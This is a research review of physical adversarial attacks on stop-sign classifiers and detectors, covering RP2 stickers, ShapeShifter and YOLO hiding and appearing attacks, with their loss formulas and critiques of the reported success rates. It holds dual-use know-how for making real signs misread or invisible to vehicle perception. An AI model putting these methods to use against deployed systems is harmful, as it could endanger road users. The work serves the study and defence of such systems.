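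The group chose this test because they expected a car to classify a series of frames and go with the majority. "Speed Limit 45" would easily win such a vote. Voting helps against random errors, but these stickers caused the same error in one frame after another.

### Cropping and access to the weights

In all these tests, the group cropped the photographs by hand so that the altered signs lined up with the clean images they had given RP2. Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the rectangle test with random crops that always contained at least most of the sign. The rate for the target label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rate for any wrong label with these crops was 90% on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

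With random crops, the rectangular stickers had less control over which label the classifier chose, but the classifier still mislabeled most crops. It is less clear how many of these errors the stickers caused, because a loose crop can cause errors by itself and the group gives no error rate for clean signs under the same random crops. On GTSRB-CNN, the error rate was even higher than the 87% (13 of 15) measured with careful crops.

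RP2's other main limit is that it needs the classifier's weights. The group left open whether an attacker without them could mount a similar attack. *GRAPHITE* (2020) describes a method that needs only the final label and chooses the sticker area automatically. On German signs, it found attacks with some robustness to changes of view for 92.2% of the pairs of true and target labels it tried. These attacks used 566 queries and covered about a tenth of the image on average. The attacker must still be able to query the model.

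*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a small physical test of whether RP2 attacks transfer between models. It used RP2 to compute two horizontal bars against models other than those tested, then stuck the printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Four newer networks classified photographs taken from 76 to 458 cm (15 ft) away, and without the paper's defense they were right in only 6 of 16 cases. This suggests that RP2 patterns can transfer to some extent, though any wrong label counted as a successful attack and all the photographs were taken at close range.

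### Other networks

LISA-CNN became a standard target, though it may be unusually easy to fool. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which looks for stickers that work on many signs, tests them only on LISA-CNN. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks on both the American and the German signs, including the LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN designs. A third design, CNN-STN, contains a module that can rotate and rescale the image before the network classifies it. They attacked each network with two versions of a method modeled on RP2, an inconspicuous one limited to black, white and gray and a visible one with fewer restrictions.

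For the physical test, the researchers pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera toward them. The rates below are the percentage of altered images that received the target label.

| Network design | American signs, inconspicuous | American signs, visible | German signs, inconspicuous | German signs, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
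| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The LISA-CNN design trained on American signs, which Evtimov and colleagues had used, was the easiest to attack. The same design trained on German signs resisted the inconspicuous version almost completely. Accuracy on clean signs did not indicate how vulnerable a network was, since all eight networks trained on American signs scored between 99.2% and 99.9%. Five of the eight were general-purpose designs, which Pavlitska and colleagues tested only with digital images. Two of these, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both versions of the attack.

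Some of the low rates may reflect a weaker attack. For the optimization, Pavlitska and colleagues simulated all changes of view instead of photographing signs under varied conditions. They also printed whole signs, whereas the RP2 group had enlarged separate stickers by hand. This may partly explain why the GTSRB-CNN design, trained on German signs, gave the target label at most 4.62% of the time in their test, compared with 87.5% of frames in the 2017 drive-by. But a weaker attack can't explain the differences within the table, where the same method succeeded every time on one network and never on another.

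## The 2017 dispute over whether detectors are fooled

In July 2017, shortly before the first RP2 paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that printed perturbations would rarely fool an automated car. They reasoned that a pattern may fool a detector from one distance, but a moving car's camera records the sign from many. If the detector is right in most frames, a majority vote over recent frames will still make the car stop.

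### A4 prints at two distances

The group took 180 photographs of stop signs through the passenger window of a car. They computed perturbations against YOLO for 100 of them and against a German-sign classifier, retrained to include American stop signs, for another 30. They used three methods: the one-step fast gradient sign method, an iterative version with 20 smaller steps, and L-BFGS, the solver that Szegedy and colleagues had used. They deliberately let the first two make large changes, up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels for each pixel value. To attack YOLO, they pushed every number in its output toward zero so that it would detect nothing.

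They then cropped the signs, perturbed the crops, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the pages from 0.5 and 1.5 m. At those distances, a sign that fills the width of an A4 page looks as large as a 76 cm sign does from about 1.8 and 5.4 m (6 and 18 ft).

Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working once the image has gone through a printer and a camera:

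$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k\big)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}}.$$

Here $X^k$ is a clean image, $X^k_{adv}$ is its perturbed version, $y^k$ is the correct label and $T$ is the process of printing and photographing. $C$ is 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and a bar over $C$ swaps these values. A high destruction rate therefore means that the attack often stops working after the image is printed and photographed. The experiments tested YOLO on all the prints, including those with patterns computed to fool the classifier.

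| Pattern computed against | Method | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None (clean print) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| YOLO | One-step | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean print) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | One-step | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
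| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

For the iterative attack on YOLO, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% with distance, and Lu and colleagues took this as their best evidence that distance defeats the perturbation. But YOLO detected the attacked prints about equally often from both distances (29% and 27%), while its detection rate for clean prints fell from 65% to 28%. The published destruction rates fit denominators of 65 and 28, the numbers of clean prints that YOLO detected at each distance. The 28 signs that it still detected from 1.5 m were presumably the easiest to detect, and so perhaps the hardest to hide. Some of the increase may come from this selection.

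YOLO also performed poorly on these images even without perturbations. It detected only 30% of the clean signs in the original 100 scenes, many of which showed a small, distant sign, and 11% of those in the clean crops.

One exception was the one-step pattern computed against the classifier, which grew stronger with distance. Its destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m, though the samples were small (the percentages fit 14 of 20 prints and 2 of 9). Lu and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that the patterns against the classifier were coarser than those against YOLO, and coarse patterns remain visible from farther away. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance. They tested only two distances, both equivalent to being within 18 ft of a real sign, so the results can't show how wide each pattern's effective range is.

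More importantly, none of the patterns had been optimized for more than one view. Lu and colleagues also concede that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of the optimization went into changing box coordinates and other outputs unrelated to the stop sign label.

The paper also includes a test from a moving car. The researchers stuck printed signs, clean and perturbed, onto a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, with a webcam on the windshield and YOLO running on two frames per second. At 20 mph, a car covers about 4.5 m between frames. YOLO rarely got the perturbed signs wrong. In one run, it labeled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or frames, so this test supports the claim only loosely.

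OpenAI responded within days with a post on July 17, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile, since enlarging a perturbed picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. In the first version of the paper that introduced EOT, Athalye and colleagues compared three ways of making such a picture work at magnifications from 1 to 5. Optimizing at one magnification produced a picture that worked only there. Optimizing at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produced one that worked at those five but failed in between. EOT produced one that worked across the whole range. The Illinois patterns therefore probably failed because of how the group had computed them. But Athalye and colleagues had tested a classifier, so the question about detectors remained open.

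### Detectors on the RP2 signs

By October, the RP2 group had published its stop signs, and the Illinois researchers tested them on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detected the altered sign in every image they took from the RP2 paper. In the drive-by videos, both detected the poster and the stickered sign about as well as a clean sign, and the results were similar in full-resolution copies that the RP2 group supplied. Faster R-CNN was more accurate, and YOLO lost the sign sooner as it got smaller in the image.

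Lu and colleagues published no frame counts and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance testing. The accompanying videos and sample frames make the basic finding credible, but it is a finding about transfer. The RP2 group had computed the patterns against LISA-CNN, so the patterns' failure on detectors is weak evidence of how patterns computed for those detectors would perform.

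The paper's longer-lasting contribution was its account of why attacking a classifier differs from attacking a detector. It makes four arguments.

The RP2 group cropped each image closely to the sign and resized the crop. This gave the sign nearly the same size and position in every input and removed much of the slant, so the experiments had not really tested the claim that the stickers work across distances and angles. However, resizing cannot restore detail that the camera lost, so a sticker still has to fool the classifier without that detail.

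The classifiers also took inputs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Lu and colleagues suspected that an attacker has to change fewer pixels in such a small image, whereas each cell of YOLO's grid covers at least 64 by 64 pixels. This is the weakest of the four arguments, because a distant sign doesn't fill a cell. With the camera from the earlier example, a stop sign 40 ft away is 62 pixels wide in an image 1,280 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to YOLO's input width of 448 pixels leaves the sign about 22 pixels wide, narrower than in the classifier's crop.

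Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. The usual test counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5, so a box of the right size passes even when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The pattern therefore appears in a different place in each box and has to work in all of them. In Eykholt and colleagues' later test with random crops, however, the classifiers still mislabeled most of the signs with stickers.

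Finally, a detector can use the scene around the sign. YOLO's cells use pixels outside the bounding box as well as inside it. The July data support this, since YOLO detected clean signs in 30% of the full scenes but only 11% of the crops.

Lu and colleagues also raised a theoretical doubt. A classifier that does well on test images must rarely encounter adversarial ones, so these must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A sticker that works from every distance and two directions of tilt needs a continuous three-dimensional set of misclassified images within that tiny part. Lu and colleagues saw no reason for a network's errors to be arranged this way, and thought it simpler to assume that close cropping had removed the variation. Another possible explanation is that the attacker's optimization, as in EOT, searches for such a set. In the OpenAI tests, the magnification varied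 by a factor of five, and cropping did not remove that variation.

They concluded only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, not that detectors are immune. This was a narrower claim than the title of the July paper. They thought a pattern that works occasionally, under the right circumstances, was more likely to exist than one that works from everywhere. The final RP2 paper nevertheless summarizes their earlier experiments as showing that "current detectors cannot be attacked".

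Detectors had already proved easy to fool with digitally altered images. In March, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) had attacked Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. A perturbation computed against only the usual 300 or so proposed boxes can fail because the detector proposes new boxes for the altered image. Xie and colleagues therefore relaxed non-maximum suppression until about 3,000 boxes remained, and attacked all those that overlapped an object and gave its label some confidence. Almost any new box was then within a few pixels of one they had attacked. On one version of Faster R-CNN, mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 69.14% to 5.92%. The same perturbations with their pixels shuffled left it at 68.68%.

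### A printed sign that Faster R-CNN misses

In December, three of the Illinois researchers reported a physical attack of their own. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, recorded 22 videos while approaching stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop and five for testing. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, which let them project one flat pattern $P$ onto the sign with the right slant, size and brightness. They then minimized

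$$\frac{m_1(P)+m_2(P)+\dots+m_N(P)}{N},\qquad m_i(P)=\max_{b\in B_i(P)} s(b).$$

Here $B_i(P)$ is the set of boxes in which Faster R-CNN detects a stop sign when the pattern is on the sign in frame $i$, and $s(b)$ is the score of box $b$. The objective is the highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged over the $N$ frames. Each step changed a pixel value by the smallest possible amount, up or down, and the optimization took hundreds or thousands of steps. With larger steps, it tended to stall.

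A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single image. A pattern that worked in all the videos had to alter the sign heavily, even when the group penalized its distance from a normal stop sign. They made three of these patterns, using a large fixed number of steps for the last, which they say made it look much more extreme. All three worked as digital images. Faster R-CNN had detected the unaltered sign in every frame, but it detected the sign in only 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third.

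Transfer to YOLO was weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the digital patterns as fooling YOLO about half the time, but its detailed counts show that YOLO still detected the sign in 185 of 260 frames (71%). "About half" fits only the frames with trees behind the sign, where YOLO detected it in 47 of 104. Against the sky, YOLO detected it in 138 of 156.

For the physical test, Lu and colleagues printed the patterns, stuck them on a 30-inch stop sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 65% of the frames with the first pattern and 43% with the second, compared with 58% and 48% for a clean sign nearby. Only the extreme pattern made a clear difference. The table shows that pattern's total results over both backgrounds and over a darker and a brighter version of the sign.

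| Distance | Extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN | Clean sign, Faster R-CNN | Extreme pattern, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) | 27 of 89 (30%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) | 44 of 69 (64%) |
| All | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) | 105 of 209 (50%) |

The clean sign was only 20 inches wide. Faster R-CNN would probably have detected a 30-inch clean sign more often, so the comparison likely understates the patterns' effect and may miss some effect from the first two. The paper gives no counts for YOLO on the clean sign, so it is unclear how many of YOLO's misses the pattern caused.

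The extreme pattern reduced detection much more against trees than against the sky. With trees behind the signs, Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the extreme pattern in 13 of 77 frames and the clean sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the figures were 65 of 132 and 80 of 128. Chen and colleagues, who later attacked the same detector, objected that the altered sign stood out so poorly from its background that even people would have trouble seeing it. The figures are consistent with that objection, and some of the effect may be ordinary camouflage. Testing a sign painted in similar colors without optimization would have helped to settle how much.

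This group could not get stickers to work. When they changed only part of a sign, the attack sometimes hid distant signs in digital images, but not signs at medium or close range.

### The RP2 group's stickers for YOLO

The same month, the RP2 group announced that stickers could hide a stop sign after all. For *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attached two colored rectangles to a real sign, above and below the lettering. They ran YOLO v2 at its default threshold on photographs and a short video, and it detected the sign only when the camera was close. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues from the end of December 2017, puts that distance at about 3 to 4 ft. The same stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in "many" frames, although the group had not optimized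 them against that model.

The note contains no success rates, and the group held back the algorithm for a later paper, so nobody else could check the demonstration from the note alone. Chen and colleagues complained about these omissions and noted that the video showed only a short-range indoor test. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported that YOLO v2 missed a sign with stickers in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones.

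The note did support the October view that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they had to simulate more varied conditions for a detector.

### Which claims survived

The claim that no physical object had fooled a detector held for about two months. The advice in the July paper's title did not hold up either, because it was based on patterns that nobody had optimized for a moving camera.

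The July finding about those patterns has held up. Athalye reproduced it, and the December experiments by Lu and colleagues are consistent with it. When they halved the resolution of ten images with single-view perturbations and enlarged them again, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in all ten. The October paper was also right that success against a classifier doesn't carry over to a detector. The RP2 group had to extend its method before its stickers worked on YOLO.

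In December, the Illinois researchers kept their claim that the search for boxes acts as "a form of natural defense" and explains why their patterns had to be so large. Their own results give this little support. Faster R-CNN also searched for boxes in the single-image attacks, where a tiny change was enough, as it was for Xie and colleagues. The changes became large when one pattern had to work across many views, and Athalye and colleagues found that wider ranges of views require larger changes to fool classifiers too. Measuring the effect of the box search would require attacking a classifier and a detector with the same views and the same limit on the size of the change, which none of the 2017 papers did.

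## ShapeShifter: stop signs that Faster R-CNN reads as other objects

The December 2017 patterns by Lu and colleagues could only hide a stop sign. Four researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel designed ShapeShifter to make Faster R-CNN detect the sign as an object of their choice, such as a person. They describe the attack in a conference paper and in a preprint titled *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018). Pavlitska and colleagues call it the first work to focus on targeted attacks on stop-sign detection. ShapeShifter is a poster attack because the print replaces the whole sign, but the pattern changes only the red area.

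### Attacking every proposed region

Because Faster R-CNN can still find the sign in any region that the attack leaves alone, Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all the proposed regions:

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r_i\in rpn(M_t(x,\tanh(x')))}L_{F_i}\big(M_t(x,\tanh(x')),\,y'\big)\Big]+c\,\big\|\tanh(x')-x_o\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x_o$ is the image of a normal stop sign and $\tanh(x')$ is the altered sign. The operation $M_t$ moves, rotates and scales the altered sign at random, as in EOT, and pastes it onto a background photograph $x$. The first stage of the detector, $rpn$, proposes $m$ regions in the resulting picture. $L_{F_i}$ is the second stage's loss for the attacker's label $y'$ in region $r_i$. For an untargeted pattern, the researchers raised the loss for "stop sign" instead.

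Eykholt and colleagues minimized the highest stop-sign probability in any box to hide stop signs from YOLO v2. Each step of that optimization acts only on the box with the highest score, while ShapeShifter averages its loss over all the regions and so acts on them all at once.

Computing the gradient is difficult because the detector removes most of its proposals by non-maximum suppression before it labels the rest. This step either keeps a box or deletes it, so it gives the optimization no slope to follow. For example, if a small change to the pattern lowers a box's score from 0.80 to 0.79, the same boxes may survive, or one may suddenly replace another.

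Chen and colleagues got around this by treating the list as fixed within each iteration:

1. They pasted the current pattern into random scenes and ran the first stage, including the removal of duplicates.
2. They took the surviving regions as constants and computed the second stage's loss in each.
3. They computed how this loss responds to the pattern's pixels and updated the pattern.
4. They ran the first stage again, which could now propose different regions.

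The gradient in step 3 leaves out the update's effect on the list of proposals. This matters little if the list changes slowly between iterations, and Chen and colleagues report that the approximation was good enough in practice.

The tanh function keeps the pixel values valid because its output always lies between −1 and 1, the range to which colors are scaled. The optimization can therefore change $x'$ freely, without the clipping that projected gradient descent needs after each step. Chen and colleagues took this technique from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on image classifiers.

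### The constant c and the red area

The constant $c$ sets the penalty for visible differences from a normal stop sign. Chen and colleagues chose it by hand for each pattern, aiming for a high success rate in digital tests while keeping the sign as red as possible. They made two versions of each pattern. The "high-confidence" version used a smaller $c$ and was more conspicuous, with values of 0.005 for "person" and 0.002 for "sports ball" and the untargeted pattern. The "low-confidence" version used 0.01 for "person" and 0.005 for the other two.

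ShapeShifter left the white lettering alone because the last term of the objective is a poor measure of what people notice. That term treats a change of a given size the same on any color, but the paper argues that people are more sensitive to color changes on lighter objects.

The choice of target label was also limited. ShapeShifter used "person" and "sports ball" because these objects are fairly close to a stop sign in size and shape. The detector could find some objects, such as kites, even when they were small in the image, but it missed small trucks, so a distant sign may be too small to be detected as a truck.

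### The indoor test

The researchers printed the signs and photographed them indoors from the same 15 positions that the RP2 group had used for its classifiers. They ran the photographs through a ready-made Faster R-CNN model trained on COCO, with Inception-v2 as its feature extractor. They recorded the label with the highest confidence and ignored detections below 0.3. The table shows these labels for the high-confidence patterns.

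| Distance | Positions | "Person" pattern | "Sports ball" pattern | Untargeted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 5 | 4 person, 1 stop sign | 1 sports ball, 3 cake, 1 stop sign | 2 clock, 1 cake, 2 stop sign |
| 10 ft | 3 | 3 person | 3 cake | 3 clock |
| 15 and 20 ft | 4 | 3 person, 1 nothing | 2 sports ball, 2 cake | 4 clock |
| 25 to 40 ft | 3 | 3 person | 3 sports ball | 1 nothing, 2 stop sign |
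| Target label | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) | – |
| Any error | 15 | 14 (93%) | 14 (93%) | 11 (73%) |

The "sports ball" attack succeeded from 40% of the positions, including all five at 20 ft or more but only one of the ten closer ones. The untargeted attack worked best at middle distances. It succeeded from all seven positions between 10 and 20 ft, but at 25 ft the detector found the stop sign with a confidence of 0.91.

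Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 makes it harder to hide a sign than the software's default of 0.5 would, because the detector reports stop signs that it would otherwise discard. They describe the lower threshold as stricter on the attacker, but it makes targeted attacks easier, because weak detections of the target label also count. Four of the 13 "person" detections had confidences between 0.41 and 0.49, so at the default threshold the targeted success rate would fall from 87% to 60%, while the rate for any error would stay at 93%.

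The low-confidence patterns did much worse. The "person" pattern produced its target label in 13% of the photographs and the "sports ball" pattern in 27%, and the untargeted pattern caused an error in 53%. A larger $c$ probably explains most of the drop, but the printer may also have contributed. To save time, the researchers printed the high-confidence signs on a Canon photo printer and the low-confidence ones on an HP DesignJet.

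At 60 degrees, all six signs failed to fool the detector, which found a stop sign each time with confidences from 0.70 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated this kind of distortion. Their random views rotated the sign within the picture but never showed it from the side, which at 60 degrees makes it look half as wide. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this limit of EOT. The failure matters little in traffic, though, because the signs were photographed at 60 degrees only from 5 ft away. A camera there is about 2.5 ft short of the sign and 4.3 ft to the side, so the car has almost passed it.

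### The drive-by test

For the drive-by test, the researchers put each high-confidence sign next to a real stop sign in a parking lot. They drove toward the pair from about 200 ft away at 5 to 15 mph, with an iPhone on the windshield recording at 24 frames per second. They then ran the detector on every frame, and it found the real sign in all of them. This is a better control than Lu and colleagues had, because the two signs appear in the same frames, at nearly the same distance and in the same light.

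| Pattern | Frames | Wrong object | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 190 (47%), all "person" | 214 (53%) | 1 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 161 (36%), all "sports ball", one also "apple" | 284 (64%) | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 6 (2%), all "bird" | 361 (98%) | 0 |

In these three videos, the detector labeled an altered sign "stop sign" in only one of 1,217 frames.

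As a targeted attack, it was much less reliable. The preprint's claim that the detector "consistently" mistook the signs for the target objects doesn't fit the counts, since neither targeted pattern produced its label in even half the frames. By far the most common result was no detection, which occurred in 859 frames. This could matter on the road, because a car might slow down if it detects a person at the roadside but has no reason to if it detects nothing.

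Some of the missed detections may also have occurred simply because large off-color areas make a sign harder to find, even if nobody optimized the pattern. The researchers did not test a sign with an unoptimized pattern. That doesn't explain the 190 "person" frames, because arbitrary paint is unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen label so often.

The results from the indoor photographs poorly predicted those from the videos. Indoors, the detector labeled the untargeted sign "clock" with a confidence of 0.99 from every position between 10 and 20 ft. In the parking-lot videos, it never used that label. It also never detected a stop sign there, although it had indoors at 25 and 40 ft. The light, background and camera all differed between the two tests, so it is hard to say which mattered.

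The number of frames also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each count comes from one video, and if the 405 frames cover 200 ft, the car moved only about half a foot between frames. Neighboring frames are therefore nearly identical, and a second drive on a different day would have added more evidence than another few hundred frames.

### Other detectors

Chen and colleagues also tested their indoor photographs on other COCO-trained detectors. They counted an attack as failed if the model found a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.3, even if it also found a person or a ball. The table gives the number of photographs, out of 15, in which each model still found the stop sign. SSD and R-FCN are two other detector designs, and the second part of each model's name is the feature extractor.

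| Model | "Person" | "Sports ball" | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (the model attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

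Chen and colleagues conclude that the patterns mostly fail to transfer to other models. This is true of the untargeted pattern, since the seven other models missed the stop sign in only 3 of 105 cases. The "person" pattern transferred more often than their conclusion suggests. The models missed the stop sign with that pattern in 45 of 105 cases, and three of them missed it in at least 11 of 15 photographs. Difficult viewing positions alone do not explain those misses, because two of those three models found the stop sign with the untargeted pattern from all 15 positions, and the third found it from 12.

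The paper suggests that the attack transferred poorly because it optimizes over many steps, since iterative attacks on classifiers also tend to transfer badly. The researchers did not test this, and it wouldn't explain why the three patterns, which came from the same procedure, transferred so differently. Similarity between the models doesn't explain the results well either. SSD with Inception-v2 has the same feature extractor as the attacked model and still found most of the signs, while SSD with MobileNet-v2 missed most of the "person" signs.

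Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found that the feature extractor affects how well attacks transfer, though those attacks were digital changes to whole images. The Qualcomm group also printed its own ShapeShifter sign and drove a test vehicle toward it from 50 m away. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 m, but a second model in the vehicle, which traces the outline of each object, still found the stop sign at both distances. The paper gives no frame counts, so the test confirms that the method can work on another system but not how often it does.

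Later work sometimes understates ShapeShifter's results. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compare it with their own attack and list its limits as a distance of 12 m, an angle of 15 degrees and no ability to transfer. They took these limits from the published indoor test, and the first two mostly reflect where the camera was placed. No indoor photograph was taken from farther than 40 ft (12 m), and those taken from 15 or 20 ft were at angles of 15 degrees or less. The "person" pattern worked at 45 degrees from 5 ft, and in the drive-by videos the signs went almost entirely undetected on an approach from 200 ft.

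### Conspicuous signs and an off-the-shelf detector

Chen and colleagues expect that most people would notice something odd about the signs and that someone with training might guess the purpose, but that nobody would take them for anything other than stop signs. The "sports ball" pattern looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in the upper right corner, and the detector labels that part as a ball. The researchers admit that this might seem unfair, since the detector is arguably right about the ball, but it still misses the stop sign around it. This objection doesn't apply to the "person" pattern, because nothing in it looks like a person.

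Chen and colleagues also doubt that many real systems use a ready-made detector like the one they attacked, and ask why a safety-critical system would need to recognize sports balls. A detector trained for driving would probably have different labels and weights, and the transfer results give little reason to expect that a sign computed for one model would work on another. An attacker with the weights of a driving detector could run the same optimization against it, but the paper does not show whether that would work.

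## Hiding and inventing stop signs in YOLO

ShapeShifter was designed to make Faster R-CNN report the wrong object. Two other groups tried to control whether a detector reports a stop sign at all. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLO v2 with posters and stickers that hide a real stop sign from the detector, and with other stickers that make it report a stop sign on a bare wall. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN from up to 25 m away.

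### Every box or a single box

A detector reports a stop sign if at least one box scores above the confidence threshold. If $s_b$ is the stop-sign score of box $b$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the two attacks succeed when

$$\text{hiding: } \max_b s_b<\tau, \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } \max_b s_b>\tau .$$

The formulas for the hiding and appearing attacks differ by one symbol, but a hiding attack has to keep all 1,805 of YOLO v2's boxes below the threshold. An appearing attack needs only one box above it, and the attacker can choose which.

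To hide a sign, attackers minimize the highest box score, or several of the highest, rather than the average over all the boxes. The average can be close to zero while the detector still finds the sign. If one box scores 0.9 and the other 1,804 score zero, the average is 0.0005. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) minimizes the highest score among the boxes that overlap a person. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), which attacks detectors that combine several sensors, lowers the scores of the top $k$ boxes together in case the detector would otherwise use the next-best box.

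A hiding attack also has to overcome a real sign. Stickers that cover a fifth of it leave most of the red octagon visible, and the sign becomes clearer as the camera approaches. In an appearing attack, the pattern has to supply every feature the detector uses, and it loses detail with distance. Hiding should therefore be easier from far away and appearing easier up close. If a car keeps recognized signs in memory, hiding becomes at least as hard as appearing, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

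### Hiding a sign from YOLO v2

For each picture, YOLO v2 outputs a block of 19 × 19 × 425 numbers. The first two dimensions are the grid. The 425 numbers for each cell describe five boxes with 85 numbers each: four for position and size, one for the box confidence, and 80 for the label probabilities. Eykholt and colleagues defined the hiding loss as

$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\;P(s,b,\text{stop sign}),$$

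where $P$ is the probability of "stop sign" in box $b$ of cell $s$ for the picture $x$.

The attack used this loss in place of RP2's classifier loss, along with the random positions and rotations and the total variation penalty described earlier. The paper's introduction also lists random changes of size, but its description of the method doesn't.

The group tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, one above the word STOP and one below. They started recording 30 ft from the sign and stopped when no part of it was in view. They did not film from a vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the YOLO videos would have lasted seven or eight seconds, so the camera would have approached at walking pace.

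The table gives the number of frames in which each detector failed to find the stop sign. The group had optimized the patterns only against YOLO v2.

| Test | Poster, YOLO v2 | Stickers, YOLO v2 | Poster, Faster R-CNN | Stickers, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

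Indoors, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 as often as the poster did, although they covered only about a quarter of the sign. They did especially badly when the sign began to leave the frame and part of the pattern was out of view. The poster did not have this problem, presumably because any visible part of the sign still carried some of the pattern.

The low threshold of 0.1 for YOLO v2 made the sign harder to hide, since it would have counted as hidden in at least as many frames at the default threshold. The threshold for Faster R-CNN was 0.8, so a stop sign detected with a score of 0.7 counted as hidden.

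They did not report how often either detector missed a clean sign on the same path. This omission matters most for the lowest rate in the table, 18.9% for the stickers on Faster R-CNN outdoors. In the Illinois drive-by test, Faster R-CNN missed a clean sign in 26% of the frames, though that sign was smaller and often farther away. The poster's 85.9% rate indoors is much better evidence of transfer, since a detector would be very unlikely to miss that many clean signs within 30 ft.

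Eykholt and colleagues again assume that a car acts on the result it gets in most frames, and under that rule their attack would succeed against YOLO v2. But YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign in more than a third of the outdoor frames, so a car that keeps a sign in memory after a few detections could still stop.

### Stickers that YOLO v2 detects as stop signs

The optimization for the appearing attack first raises the confidence that a chosen box contains some object. Once that confidence exceeds 0.2, the optimization raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. A box with a confidence of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 scores 0.1, which just meets the threshold the group used.

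The printed formula doesn't match this description. It is

$$J_c=o+(1-o)\,P(s,b,\text{stop sign}),$$

where $o$ is 1 if the box confidence exceeds 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Above 0.2, $J_c$ equals 1 whatever the label, so the formula stops rewarding the label exactly when the second stage should begin. The experiments presumably followed the description.

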